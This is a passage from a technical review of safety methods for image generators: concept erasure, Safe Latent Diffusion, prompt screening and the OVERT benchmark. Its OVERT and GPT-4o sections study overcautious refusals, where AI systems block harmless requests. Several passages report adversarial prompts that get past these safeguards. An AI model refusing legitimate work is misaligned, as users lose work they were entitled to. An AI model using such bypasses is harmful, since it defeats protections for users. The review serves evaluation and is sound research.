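L_neighbours measures how much the edit changes the pattern of similarities between each prompt and its 15 nearest neighbours in the original encoder. It equals 1 minus the correlation between the similarities before and after the edit, so it is zero if the pattern is unchanged.

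Restoring the original pattern can bring back some nudity, because the pattern includes any links between harmless prompts and nudity. SAGE therefore adds the vector for "nudity" to every harmless prompt before it calculates the edited similarities. Without that step, remaining nudity in the smaller test was 4.3% instead of 1.1%.

| Loss terms | TIFA | FID | Nudity remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| DES alone | 71.6 | 16.23 | 1.0% |
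| DES + spread | 74.5 | 15.74 | 1.1% |
| DES + neighbours | 76.0 | 15.99 | 1.7% |
| DES + both (SAGE) | 75.4 | 15.93 | 1.2% |

Each term recovers most of the loss by itself, which supports the diagnosis for DES. This evidence is not conclusive, because any term that keeps the encoder closer to its original state would probably help. SAGE also changes the relative distances between prompts considerably. Across all pairs of 400 harmless prompts, the rank correlation between the original and edited distances was 0.34 for DES and 0.65 for SAGE, so an edited encoder can have near-normal TIFA scores without fully preserving the original distances.

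The removal figure may slightly overstate the method's success, because the team chose 15 neighbours after trying seven values on prompts sampled from its own test sets. Remaining nudity was 1.1% at 15 and between 1.4% and 4.1% at the other six values, with no steady trend, so the result at 15 looks as much like noise as a true optimum.

SAGE did less well on Stable Diffusion 2.1. The TIFA score fell from 79.1 to 75.7, and 12.2% of the test prompts still produced nudity. With AlignGuard, another method, TIFA fell about as much and 36.5% of the prompts still produced nudity. All of these results come from the team that designed SAGE, and an independent test would be useful.

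### Why the two studies disagree about MACE

MACE lowered the GenEval score by 15.9% in Koma and colleagues' study and by 40.5% in Yousaf and colleagues'. Only Koma and colleagues' average includes the position test, but that does not explain the gap, since their figure would be 15.3% without it.

Differences in how the two teams ran the benchmarks are also unlikely to be the cause, because their results for AdvUnlearn agree closely. Its GenEval loss was 10.2% in one study and 10.9% in the other. On T2I-CompBench++, its colour scores were 0.17 and 0.19, and its counting scores were 0.23 and 0.21. MACE's colour scores were 0.26 and 0.18, and its counting scores were 0.36 and 0.29. The two teams most likely tested different copies of MACE.

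In *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained MACE on Stable Diffusion 1.4 several times with different targets. With nudity as the only theme, FID on 10,000 COCO captions was between 21.2 and 21.7 and CLIPScore was 23.9. With 14 keywords covering nudity, violence and horror, FID was 51.24 and CLIPScore 16.39, the worst of the 13 methods they compared. When the target was nudity, training on 20 images did about the same damage as training on 1,000.

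Yousaf and colleagues used publicly released copies of the methods they compared. Their CLIPScore for MACE, 23.8, is almost the same as Chen and colleagues' nudity-only figure. Koma and colleagues do not say where their copies came from, but their copy of MACE looks like a weaker edit. It raised FID by only one point and removed less nudity than RECE (89.5% against 97.5%). In Yousaf and colleagues' study, MACE and RECE still produced nudity on about the same share of I2P's sexual prompts, 6.3% and 6.0%. A weaker edit would explain both the lower removal and the smaller damage, but confirming this would require the missing settings.

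A single number for "MACE" therefore means little without the list of concepts it was trained to remove. Results for RECE vary less. It lost 7.6% on GenEval in Yousaf and colleagues' study, and a third team measured a fall from 42.08% to 38.36%, or about 9%.

### Training against adversarial prompts

AdvUnlearn damages composition badly in both studies, and its designers knew from the start that their approach reduced image quality. In *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) added adversarial training to ESD. In each round, the program looks for an altered prompt that makes the current model draw nudity again, then trains the model to erase nudity for that prompt as well.

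In its plain form, adversarial training made the removal harder to bypass but lowered image quality. Crafted prompts succeeded 73% of the time against ESD and 43% after adversarial training. FID rose from 16.7 for the base model to 18.18 for ESD and 26.48 after adversarial training. This may be because the training has to change the model's response to many prompts instead of one, and nothing in ESD's loss protects its responses to other prompts.

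Zhang and colleagues therefore added a second term:

loss = ESD loss for the altered prompt + γ × ‖ε(x, r) − ε*(x, r)‖²

Here r is drawn from a list of harmless prompts, and the term penalises any difference between the edited model's prediction for r and the original model's. They also trained the text encoder instead of the denoiser, which they found gave a better balance between removal and image quality.

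Koma and colleagues found that the finished method lost 36.6% on T2I-CompBench++, and even more on nudity prompts rewritten to be harmless, although the repair had brought its FID to 18.48, barely above the base model's. The method's designers used FID to judge the trade-off between removal and quality, but FID can recover while the model still mixes up colours and drops objects.

Other adversarially trained methods also lose image quality. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (Saha, Anguluri and Gaur, 2026) compared nine methods of removing nudity on 5,000 COCO captions. RACE, STEREO and AdvUnlearn, which all train against adversarial prompts or word vectors, had the three worst FIDs and the three worst CLIPScores. Their FIDs were 20.38, 16.71 and 15.82, against 14.23 for the base model. RECE, which also searches for word vectors that revive the concept but corrects for them with a formula, had a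 smaller increase, to 14.91. But it resists crafted prompts less well. In Yousaf and colleagues' tests, it left nudity on 18.1% of the prompts, against 0.4% for AdvUnlearn.

### Does removal have to cost this much?

Koma and colleagues describe a consistent trade-off in which methods that erase strongly also degrade composition. Their results fit this loosely. SPM and Forget-Me-Not kept composition nearly intact but left nudity on 41% and 68% of the test prompts, and the models with the worst losses all removed nudity completely. But six models removed it completely, and their losses on T2I-CompBench++ range from 2.8% to 83.7%, so the amount of nudity removed can't explain the differences among them. Koma and colleagues also write that the damage is "neither uniform nor inevitable".

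*ACE* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) is a good test because it makes a change that ought to affect every picture. ESD changes only the prediction made with the prompt, while ACE also moves the prediction made without one towards the unwanted concept. It was designed to keep an erased concept out of pictures edited with the model as well, where the prompt may not name the concept.

That sounds backwards until it goes through classifier-free guidance. The guidance formula is the same as

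prediction = s × conditional − (s − 1) × unconditional

so at s = 7.5 the unconditional prediction counts −6.5 times. If ACE shifts it by 0.01 towards nudity, every guided prediction shifts by 0.065 away from nudity, including the one for a banana and a dog.

Wang and colleagues found that this affected related concepts and added two protections. A language model lists concepts related to the target, and one loss term keeps the predictions for those concepts as they were. The target for the unconditional prediction also changes:

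target = ε*(x) + η × [ε*(x, c) − ε*(x)] − η′γ × [ε*(x, p) − ε*(x)]

ε* is the frozen original model, c is the unwanted concept and p is a random entry from the list. The last bracket moves the prediction away from p so that guidance does not also push every picture away from p. The weight γ is larger for concepts that CLIP scores as closer to the target.

Koma and colleagues, who share no members with the ACE team, tested the method independently. ACE removed nudity on 99.5% of their prompts, matched the base model on T2I-CompBench++ and slightly beat it on GenEval, but lost 31% on layout. One run on one model does not establish that ACE is harmless, but it is evidence against the idea that near-complete removal must badly damage composition.

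In *SafeDiffusion-R1*, Kumar, Deria and colleagues (2026) report that reinforcement learning reduced nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4's pictures and improved their composition. The model draws a group of pictures for each prompt, a CLIP-style network scores how well each one matches the prompt, and training reinforces the pictures that score above the group's average. If the prompt is unsafe, the program first moves its vector in a "safe" direction, so that a safe picture scores highest. A detector found 646 exposed body parts in the base model's pictures for I2P prompts and 31 in the trained model's. The score on GenEval, which tests composition, rose from 42.08% to 47.83%.

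Part of that gain came from training on more than 7,100 prompts similar to those in GenEval. Training on nudity prompts alone still raised the score to 44.12%. This is more persuasive, although the increase amounts to only about 45 more correct pictures out of 2,212.

FID, however, worsened from 37.35 to 52.28 on 3,000 COCO captions, which Kumar and colleagues attribute to training on generated images. They give no figures for a model trained with the same rewards but no safety goal, so the general improvement may have hidden damage from removing nudity. The choice of reward also matters a great deal, since one variant of their method scored only 10.8% on GenEval.

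Some damage to concepts close to the target is unavoidable. For example, the vectors for "woman" and "nudity" overlap. Counting dogs or putting a cup to the left of a plate has no obvious overlap with nudity, and the results for ACE, ResAlign and SAGE suggest that most of the damage to such skills comes from training objectives that did not protect them. *Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery* (2026) argues that adjusting the strength of an edit does not reliably fix these failures, and presents a method that needs no training and explicitly handles the link between an adjective and its noun.

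Newer methods do not always come with the evidence needed to judge them. Saha, Anguluri and Gaur blame the trade-off on how methods choose what to erase and what to keep. Their method, PARSE, searches the generator's vocabulary for both. It removed nudity as thoroughly as any method they compared, with an FID of 14.24 against the base model's 14.23 and a CLIPScore of 31.30 against 31.36. They also propose a combined score for removal and quality, in which the quality part is 1 / (1 + log(1 + FID)). With natural logarithms and the FIDs that Koma and colleagues measured, the quality part is 0.254 for the base model and 0.252 for AdvUnlearn, although AdvUnlearn lost more than a third of its compositional score.

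## Safe Latent Diffusion: steering each image away from unwanted content

Unlike nearly every other method in the nudity tests, Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) does not change the model's weights, so an operator can edit the list of unwanted content or switch the method off at any time. Schramowski and colleagues wrote that it had "no adverse effect on overall image quality or text alignment". Other teams have since measured a small loss and found that SLD removes less unwanted content than its best-known figure suggests.

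### A third prediction at every step

SLD adds a third noise prediction to the two that classifier-free guidance makes at each step. This prediction is based on a text description of what the picture should not contain. The standard description is a string of 20 terms, including hate, suicide, nudity, blood, drug use, theft, weapons and cruelty, which operators can edit. The method needs no training and no separate classifier.

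The guided prediction is

prediction = ε + s × (ε_p − ε − γ)

where ε is the prediction without a prompt, ε_p the prediction with the user's prompt, and s the guidance scale. If γ is zero, this is the ordinary guidance formula. γ (gamma) is the safety term, and the program calculates it separately for every number in the array:

1. Subtract ε_S, the prediction for the unwanted concepts, from ε_p. If the difference is below a threshold λ, the program corrects this number. Otherwise γ is zero here.
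2. Multiply the difference by a large safety scale, ignore its sign and cap the result at 1. This is the strength of the correction, μ.
3. Set γ = μ × (ε_S − ε), then add momentum.

The published equation for the second step and the pseudo-code in the appendix both use max(1, |φ|), where φ is the scaled difference. That would make 1 the factor's minimum. But Schramowski and colleagues write that they clip the factor to avoid artefacts, and that a larger safety scale only means more values "being set to 1". Only min(1, |φ|), which makes 1 the maximum, fits that description, so the examples below use it.

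Two more features control the timing. During a warm-up period the program applies no correction, because the early steps settle the picture's composition and the correction is meant to change only details. Momentum carries part of the earlier corrections forward, so a number that is repeatedly corrected in the same direction gets a stronger push. Momentum builds up during the warm-up, so an unwanted picture already taking shape receives a strong correction as soon as the warm-up ends. If the raw correction stayed the same at every step, momentum would eventually multiply it by 1 / (1 − m), where m is the momentum scale. At 0.5, the highest scale the paper uses, the correction would eventually double.

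### One number, worked through

If the guidance scale is 7.5 and the prediction is 0.10 without the prompt and 0.30 with it, ordinary guidance gives 0.10 + 7.5 × (0.30 − 0.10) = 1.60. This example leaves out momentum.

Suppose the prediction for the unwanted concepts is 0.32. The difference, 0.30 − 0.32 = −0.02, is below the Medium setting's threshold of 0.01. Multiplying it by Medium's safety scale of 1,000 gives a size of 20, which the cap reduces to μ = 1. So γ is 0.32 − 0.10 = 0.22, and the result is 0.10 + 7.5 × (0.20 − 0.22) = −0.05. The correction more than cancels the prompt's effect on this number. With the formula as printed, μ would be 20 and the result −31.4, although the paper notes that predictions should stay between −1 and 1 to avoid poor images.

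If the prediction for the unwanted concepts is instead only 0.12, the difference is 0.18. That is well above Medium's threshold of 0.01, so Medium leaves the result at 1.60. Max, the strongest setting, has a threshold of 1.0, so it corrects this number too, with γ at 0.02, and lowers the result to 1.45. Max therefore weakens the prompt's effect even in a direction that the unwanted concepts barely share.

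The Medium setting can also change images for harmless prompts. Suppose a prompt has no effect on one number in the prediction, so that number is 0.10 with or without the prompt. If the prediction for the unwanted concepts is 0.15, the difference is −0.05 and γ is 0.05, so the result is −0.28 instead of 0.10. This can happen with a request for a banana and a dog, because the program compares predictions number by number and doesn't check whether the whole prompt is unsafe.

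The threshold also depends on the sign of the difference. If every sign in the first example is reversed (to −0.10, −0.30 and −0.32), the difference becomes +0.02 and Medium does nothing, even though the prompt pushes just as strongly towards the unwanted concepts. Max would correct both versions, which may partly explain why it removes more.

Stable Diffusion users already had a simpler tool, the negative prompt, which puts the prediction for unwanted text in place of the prediction without a prompt:

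prediction = ε_S + s × (ε_p − ε_S)

At Max almost every μ equals 1, and SLD's formula becomes ε + s × (ε_p − ε_S), which differs from the negative-prompt formula only in its starting point. Schramowski and colleagues observed that Max often behaves like a negative prompt. But negative prompts left 18% of I2P images flagged as unwanted, compared with 9% for Max, and momentum probably explains much of that gap. Using the negative prompt for safety would also take it away from users, who need it for other purposes.

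### Four settings, from Weak to Max

The paper defines four settings because an artist and a young child need different amounts of protection. The last two columns give results for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Setting | Warm-up steps | Safety scale | Threshold | Momentum scale | Unwanted images on I2P | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | – | – | – | – | 39% | 14.43 |
| Weak | 15 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 29% | 15.81 |
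| Medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 19% | 16.90 |
| Strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 13% | 18.28 |
| Max | 0 | 5,000 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 9% | 18.76 |

The weak setting usually removes superficial blood splatters but may leave nudity in oil paintings. The medium setting tends to put a nude figure in a bikini or similar, and the two strongest settings add more clothing, such as a dress. Somebody who asks for a classical nude therefore gets a dressed figure and no explanation. Schramowski and colleagues urge anyone who uses the method to state openly what it suppresses.

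The best-known result, the fall from 39% to 9%, comes from the Max setting, which goes against the paper's advice to keep the threshold at or below 0.03, use at least five warm-up steps and keep the safety scale at or below 3,000. The paper acknowledges that Max probably conflicts with the aim of changing images as little as possible. Much of the remaining 9% may be false alarms by the classifiers.

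The averages also don't show how bad the results were for the worst prompts. Without safety guidance, someone who tried 25 of the I2P prompts could expect the worst one to give a batch in which 96% of the images were unwanted. With the Max setting, the figure was still 60%, though the same false alarms inflate it.

Guidance also reduced a bias in the base model. On the "[country] body" prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated explicit nudity more than 75% of the time for Japan, about twice the average across countries. With the Strong setting, Japan's rate fell to 12%, close to the new average. Countries with higher rates before guidance still tended to have higher rates with it.

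### What the user study shows

FID worsened with each increase in guidance strength. Schramowski and colleagues argued that FID does not necessarily match what people prefer, and ran a user study. They generated ten pictures for each of 200 prompts from DrawBench, a general test set, both with and without guidance. Three paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk compared each pair. One group chose the higher-quality picture and another chose the picture that better represented the caption. Both groups could also answer that they had no preference.

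Depending on the setting, users rated the guided image at least as good in quality in 62% to 64% of judgements, and at least as good at matching the caption in 59% to 61%. The paper concludes that users "even slightly prefer" guided images.

Those percentages do not establish a preference, because they count every tie in favour of SLD. Choosing at random among the three answers would have produced 67%, more than any setting achieved. Raters preferred the unguided picture in 36% to 38% of judgements for quality and 39% to 41% for matching the caption. At Max, SLD won more often than the unguided pictures on quality only if fewer than 27% of the answers were ties.

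The paper separates ties from preferences only in a chart. According to Schramowski and colleagues, answers about quality shifted from indifference towards preferring the guided picture as the guidance got stronger, and answers about captions shifted the same way, but much less. That supports their conclusion for quality at the stronger settings. They attribute the preference to more positive sentiment in the guided pictures, such as happy pets. But a user who asked for a dog did not necessarily ask for a happy one, and a question about quality counts this change as an improvement rather than a departure from the prompt.

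### Later tests of the Medium setting

Most later comparisons use Medium, so the figure to compare them with is 19%, not 9%. Medium is also close to the default in Hugging Face's *Safe Stable Diffusion* pipeline, which uses a safety scale of 1,000 and ten warm-up steps. According to Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation*, setting the scale below 1 turns the guidance off.

The table shows how much unwanted content the Medium setting left in tests by three teams. The last row averages the results for four sets of prompts that other researchers built to defeat defences.

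| Test | Prompts | Without guidance | With Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schramowski and colleagues | I2P, all categories | 39% | 19% |
| Moon and colleagues | I2P | 34% | 16% |
| Moon and colleagues | Their own unsafe prompts | 65% | 34% |
| Yousaf and colleagues | I2P, sexual content | 34% | 21% |
| Yousaf and colleagues | Built to defeat defences | 76% | 70% |

On ordinary prompts, the Medium setting removed between about two fifths and half of the unwanted images in every test, so the original result holds up there. FID rose by 4.6 points in both later studies (from 13.20 to 17.84 for Moon and colleagues, and from 17.23 to 21.85 for Yousaf and colleagues), compared with 2.5 points in the original paper.

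Tests of what the pictures contain suggest that the loss of quality is less serious than it looks. The next table compares SLD with weight-changing methods on Moon and colleagues' words related to unsafe content.

| Method | Unsafe content remaining | Related words drawn correctly | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 65% | 61% | 13.20 |
| SLD (Medium) | 34% | 54% | 17.84 |
| ESD | 34% | 12% | 15.73 |
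| MACE | 34% | 13% | 22.15 |
| Receler | 27% | 33% | 15.88 |
| Ablating Concepts | 44% | 45% | 16.39 |

SLD, ESD and MACE left almost the same amount of unsafe content. SLD preserved more than four times as many related words as the other two, but its FID was worse than ESD's. SLD still drew a baby in all ten attempts, but it drew a recognisable machine in only four, half as many as the base model.

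For celebrities, artists and characters, Moon and colleagues replaced the list of unwanted things with the name of the concept. This cut the share of pictures showing the celebrity from 63% to 1%. Artists' styles fell from 64% to 21%, but characters only from 68% to 35%. With Pikachu's name as the unwanted text, the model still drew Pikachu half the time, while bananas again became less common, falling from eight pictures out of ten to five, and Mickey fell from nine to three. UCE had removed Pikachu almost completely and still drew bananas in six pictures out of ten, so for a single named character the weight edit did better on both measures. Unlike most of the weight edits, targeting Mickey Mouse this way preserved Minnie Mouse, who appeared in eight pictures out of ten, but Mickey also still appeared in 53% of the pictures meant to show him.

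Yousaf and colleagues tested SLD on harmless prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.4. SLD lowered the TIFA score from 76.3 to 73.9, with the largest losses on shapes and activities. It lowered the GenEval score, excluding the position test, from 60.8 to 58.4. Within GenEval, the share of images containing both of two requested objects fell more, from 34.9% to 25.8%, while counting improved slightly. The second object may get lost because SLD subtracts from the same difference between predictions that classifier-free guidance amplifies to make the model follow the prompt.

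*SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports CLIPScores on 2,000 COCO captions of 26.30 for the Medium setting and 27.28 for Max, against 28.41 for the base model. Medium also scored below Max on a second set of captions. Max should do more damage, since it applies the same correction to more of the picture and starts earlier. The two settings may have been mixed up, so the result is poor evidence about either.

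### What the low cost buys

SLD degrades images from harmless prompts, though less than most erasure methods do. Its designers had reported no degradation. Its Medium setting removes about half of the unwanted pictures that come up in ordinary use. This is useful because the prompts behind such pictures often look innocent. Schramowski and colleagues found that an automated text scorer rated only 1.5% of the I2P prompts as toxic, so a filter that looked for offensive words would have missed nearly all of them.

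The protection fails when users try to get around it. Across Yousaf and colleagues' five prompt sets, the unsafe rate was 59.8% with SLD and 67.6% without it, and much of that improvement came from I2P, which contains real users' prompts. On the hardest of the other four sets, the rate was 98.1% with or without SLD. Stronger settings help only a little. Qi and colleagues found that the Max setting still produced unsafe images for 81% and 91% of the prompts in two adversarial sets.

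In the same tests by Yousaf and colleagues, RECE and SAGE both scored higher than SLD on TIFA and left far less nudity. However, they target only nudity, while SLD's list covers 20 terms and an operator can change it in seconds. SLD therefore best suits a service that runs the model on its own servers, expects accidental unwanted images more than deliberate attacks, and may need to change its rules. It can also work alongside other defences, as it did with the filtered training data of Stable Diffusion 2.0. For applications used by children, Schramowski and colleagues recommend adding the safety checker.

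### The cost per image

SLD adds computation to every image, whereas a weight edit requires it only once. With 50 denoising steps, ordinary guidance runs the denoiser 100 times, while SLD runs it 150 times, or 50% more, because it needs a third prediction at each step. The warm-up doesn't reduce this number, because momentum builds up during those steps and depends on the third prediction. Only the Weak setting, which has no momentum, could skip that prediction for the first 15 steps, but the published pseudo-code doesn't do so.

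Moon and colleagues list SLD's computation time as zero minutes because they count only preparation and training. On the same measure, ESD took 106 minutes and UCE about six seconds. If a picture normally needs four seconds of denoising on the same hardware, SLD would add two seconds. It would then have used more computing time than UCE's edit after four pictures, and more than ESD's training after about 3,200, which a busy service would generate quickly.

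Steering can slow generation by a much larger factor in models that draw a picture in very few steps. In *Controlling Latent Diffusion Using Latent CLIP*, Becker, Wendler and colleagues (2025) steered SDXL-Turbo, which can work in a single step, by repeatedly adjusting the starting noise. This cut the share of unwanted I2P images from 32% to 16%, but increased the time per picture from 0.12 seconds to about nine seconds.

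### Correcting only what looks unsafe

SLD runs the same calculation on every request, so it could be improved by correcting only the prompts or parts of a picture that look unsafe. *Detect and Guide* (2025) applies guidance based on SLD to the regions where it detects the unwanted concept. The guidance is stronger where the detection is confident and where the region is large, and the adjustment for size is meant to avoid artefacts. The detector needs a few labelled images per concept, which makes the method slightly less convenient than SLD. *When Safety Collides* (2026) addresses the conflicts that can arise between categories of harmful content when one safeguard covers several of them. This could easily happen in SLD, which uses a single string of 20 terms.

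SAFREE works on the prompt instead, changing the vectors of words that lie close to unwanted concepts. In tests by Koma and colleagues, it lowered T2I-CompBench++ scores more than SPM, UCE or ACE did, which suggests that it also alters many harmless prompts.

Qi and colleagues' SafeGuider scores each prompt for safety and edits only those that score too low. The text encoder adds a marker at the end of every prompt, and the team found that this marker's vector captures the meaning of the whole prompt. They trained a small three-layer network to give this vector a safety score between 0 and 1. A prompt that scores above 0.5 goes to the unchanged model. For any other prompt, the program tries leaving out different words, keeping the six best versions at each stage, until the remaining text scores at least 0.8 and its vector is still reasonably similar to the original.

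This makes almost no difference on harmless prompts. The network wrongly flagged 0.15% of COCO captions and 0.70% of another set, and CLIPScore on the COCO captions matched the base model's, at 28.41. It missed 5.48% of the sexual I2P prompts. Suspicious requests account for most of the extra time. Reading the vector added 0.04 seconds to a generation time of about 65 seconds on the team's hardware, while rewriting every prompt would have added about 23 seconds. The complete method averaged 76.85 seconds, but that depends on how many test prompts needed rewriting, and the method would add much less time for a service with mostly harmless traffic.

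The rewriting step also changes what happens to the few harmless prompts that the network misclassifies. Used alone, the network would falsely refuse them. With rewriting, the user receives a picture that may lack something the prompt asked for. Qi and colleagues count this as a success because every request produces an image, but the user cannot tell that the program dropped a word. The error rate may also be higher in practice, because COCO captions describe everyday scenes and few of them resemble the requests that a safety classifier is most likely to misjudge, such as a medical illustration or a battle painting.

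## False refusals: what the OVERT benchmark shows and what it leaves out

SafeGuider's classifier wrongly flagged very few photo captions, but captions of everyday photographs rarely sound dangerous. A harder test uses harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a scene from a stage production of Macbeth with a bloody dagger. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) measures how often image generators refuse 4,600 requests of this kind. It also includes 1,785 harmful requests, because a generator that accepts everything would otherwise look perfect.

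### Requests that only sound harmful

The requests cover nine categories: the privacy of individuals, information about organisations, copyright, discrimination, self-harm, sexual content, illegal activities, unethical or unsafe actions, and violence. Most of them began as questions in WildGuardMix, a dataset for testing the safety of chatbots. The team built the benchmark in four steps:

1. GPT-4o sorted WildGuardMix's harmless questions into the nine categories. When the team checked 200 of its labels, 80.5% were right.
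2. Gemini 2.0 Flash turned the questions into image requests and wrote variations. A question about James Bond's driving licence number became a request for a picture of his driving record. The questions on discrimination and violence were too odd or too mild, so Gemini wrote new requests for those two categories.
3. Gemini labelled each request as harmful or harmless. The team dropped the harmful ones, such as a picture showing how to forge a signature on a cheque, and removed near-duplicates.
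4. The team sent every remaining request eight times to Chameleon-7B, an openly released model that handles text and images, and kept only those it refused often enough.

Because Gemini had both generated and labelled the requests, two members of the team also labelled 100 requests per category. They agreed with at least 92.6% of Gemini's "harmless" labels in every category, and with all of them in four categories.

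To create the harmful set, Gemini slightly altered 1,800 of the harmless requests, 200 from each category. The Macbeth scene, for example, became a photograph of a dagger beside a dead body. The team checked 200 of the altered requests and found that 4.5% were still harmless.

For five categories, the fourth step kept a prompt if Chameleon refused it at least once in eight tries, but for illegal activities Chameleon had to refuse all eight times. High refusal rates in that category therefore partly reflect how the prompts were selected. The rates in all categories show how a system handles difficult requests, not how often it refuses ordinary users.

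### Refusal rates for five systems

Cheng and colleagues ran the 1,800 harmless requests and the harmful set through four generators, testing DALL-E 3 both through OpenAI's API and on the ChatGPT website. They counted a missing or blacked-out image as a refusal. For harmful requests, they also counted an outcome as safe if at least two of three vision-language models judged the returned picture harmless.

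| System | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused | Harmful requests with a safe outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 3.0% | 19.5% |
| DALL-E 3 (API) | 18.5% | 57.2% | 67.4% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 48.6% | 57.5% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 54.6% | 62.2% |
| DALL-E 3 (web) | 51.7% | 76.3% | 82.5% |

The test settings explain some of the spread in refusal rates. OVERT tested FLUX1.1 Pro at its lowest safety tolerance, so a more permissive setting would presumably refuse less. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large has no built-in refusal mechanism, so all its refusals come from an external checker that looks mainly for sexual content. The website was tested by hand on only 100 requests per category.

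DALL-E 3 refused harmless requests almost three times as often on the website as through the API. Cheng and colleagues suspect that OpenAI ran the same filters in both places but set a stricter policy for the general public. If so, most of the website's false refusals came from the stricter policy rather than from the generator.

The systems also differ in what they refuse. FLUX1.1 Pro refused 86.5% of the harmless requests about violence but only 3.0% of those about copyright. The DALL-E website refused 88.0% of the harmless requests in the individual privacy category, which includes the James Bond request.

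Some refusals that OVERT counts as false may have been reasonable. The judges rated between 5.4% and 10.8% of the outcomes on harmless requests as harmful, depending on the system, and copyright requests had the highest rate. A filter that inspects finished pictures would be right to block some of those pictures.

### How strong is the trade-off?

Systems that handled harmful requests more safely also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Cheng and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.898 between the two, where 1 would mean the systems fall in the same order on both measures. They call this a fundamental trade-off.

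The reported correlation coefficient probably comes from the results split by topic, which the team plots in a chart. For the five averages in the table, the coefficient is only 0.70. Some correlation is built into the measurement, because a refusal always counts as a safe outcome. A system that refused half of all requests at random would refuse half of the harmless ones and score at least 50% for safety on the harmful ones.

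The best evidence that the trade-off between blocking harmful requests and allowing harmless ones is not fixed comes from DALL-E 3 through the API. The model refused fewer harmless requests and more harmful requests than Imagen 3 or FLUX1.1 Pro. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to its text filter, which uses a language model.

Two systems refused harmless requests about illegal activities more often than harmful ones. The DALL-E website refused 74.0% of the harmless requests and 67.0% of the harmful ones, while FLUX1.1 Pro refused 72.5% and 58.4%, respectively. In one pair, a harmless request for a video game scene in which the player plans heroin smuggling routes was refused, but the harmful version, a realistic meeting of smugglers around a map, was accepted. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the refusal mechanisms may be flawed. The selection step is another possible explanation, since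 only the harmless requests had to make Chameleon refuse eight times out of eight.

### Rewriting the prompt

Commercial systems often use a language model to rewrite prompts before they reach the generator. OpenAI does this with DALL-E 3, so Cheng and colleagues had to add an instruction to stop it. They then tested whether rewriting could prevent false refusals by having Gemini make the harmless requests sound safer while keeping their meaning. People judged whether Gemini had succeeded. The table gives refusal rates before and after rewriting.

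| Category | Rewrites that kept the meaning | Imagen 3 | DALL-E 3 (web) | FLUX1.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 66.2% | 68.0% → 50.5% | 36.5% → 7.0% | 62.0% → 41.9% |
| Illegal activities | 44.0% | 48.0% → 2.0% | 74.0% → 3.0% | 72.5% → 46.0% |

Rewriting the requests reduced refusals in every case, and in three cases to 7% or less. But a third of the rewritten requests about sexual content, and more than half of those about illegal activities, no longer matched what the user wanted. Rewrites that added a harmless context, such as an educational purpose, usually kept the meaning. Those that replaced the alarming word with a vague one often changed it, so the user got a picture of something else.

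### Hard tests and ordinary use

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) gives false-refusal rates for the image generator that replaced DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT. The generator is not a diffusion model, but OpenAI puts similar safeguards around it. The chat model can refuse to start generating an image, classifiers can block the prompt, and other checks can block the finished image. The table shows how the results changed when OpenAI added the chat model's refusals to the other two safeguards.

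| Test prompts | Allowed requests refused | Unsafe results |
|---|---|---|
| From human testers trying to break the rules | 5.9% → 14.4% | 4.5% → 2.9% |
| Generated automatically for the same purpose | 10.1% → 17.0% | 3.1% → 2.5% |
| Modelled on real use | 0.4% → 0.7% | 7.1% → 6.8% |

On the human testers' prompts, the extra layer more than doubled false refusals and prevented about a third of the remaining unsafe results. The tradeoff was similar for violent, abusive and hateful imagery, where false refusals rose from 8.3% to 20.5% and unsafe results fell from 8.6% to 4.8%.

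The complete system refused 17.0% of allowed requests on one set and 0.7% on another, so the refusal rate depends heavily on which requests are tested. OVERT is deliberately difficult, so its 51.7% refusal rate for the DALL-E website doesn't show how often the site refuses everyday requests.

A false refusal also depends on whose rules apply. OpenAI decided in 2025 to refuse requests for the style of a living artist, so it would not count those refusals as false. It also began to generally allow pictures of adult public figures, which it had tried to block entirely in DALL-E. *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, a set of 6,432 risky prompts by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, includes a surreal portrait of Donald Trump among the things a defence should stop. Cheng and colleagues accept that standards differ and show how to regenerate their prompts for a stricter policy, such as one that treats crime in video games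 as unsuitable.

### What OVERT leaves out

All the refusals in OVERT come from filters around a generator. Cheng and colleagues excluded fine-tuning and inference guidance, which include ESD and Safe Latent Diffusion respectively, because, they said, such methods usually address isolated problems. The benchmark's figures therefore don't measure the effects of suppression in the weights or during generation. A developer who has erased nudity from a model can't use them to predict how the model will handle a request for a school nurse or a stage murder.

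Running OVERT on the erased model would not settle the matter either, because erased models almost never refuse openly.

Koma and colleagues come closest to measuring false refusals in erased models. They used ChatGPT to rewrite the 200 I2P prompts from their nudity-removal test as harmless requests, changing "a naked man" to "a man", for example. They then scored each picture with BVQA, which uses a question-answering model to check whether the picture shows what the new prompt describes.

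| Model | Score on the harmless rewrites | Change from base model |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.273 | – |
| UCE | 0.268 | −1.8% |
| EAP | 0.265 | −2.9% |
| Receler | 0.262 | −4.0% |
| ESD | 0.248 | −9.2% |
| ResAlign (quality) | 0.242 | −11.4% |
| SAFREE | 0.240 | −12.1% |
| ACE | 0.233 | −14.7% |
| MACE | 0.173 | −36.6% |
| ResAlign (removal) | 0.160 | −41.4% |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.097 | −64.5% |
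| SalUn | 0.070 | −74.4% |

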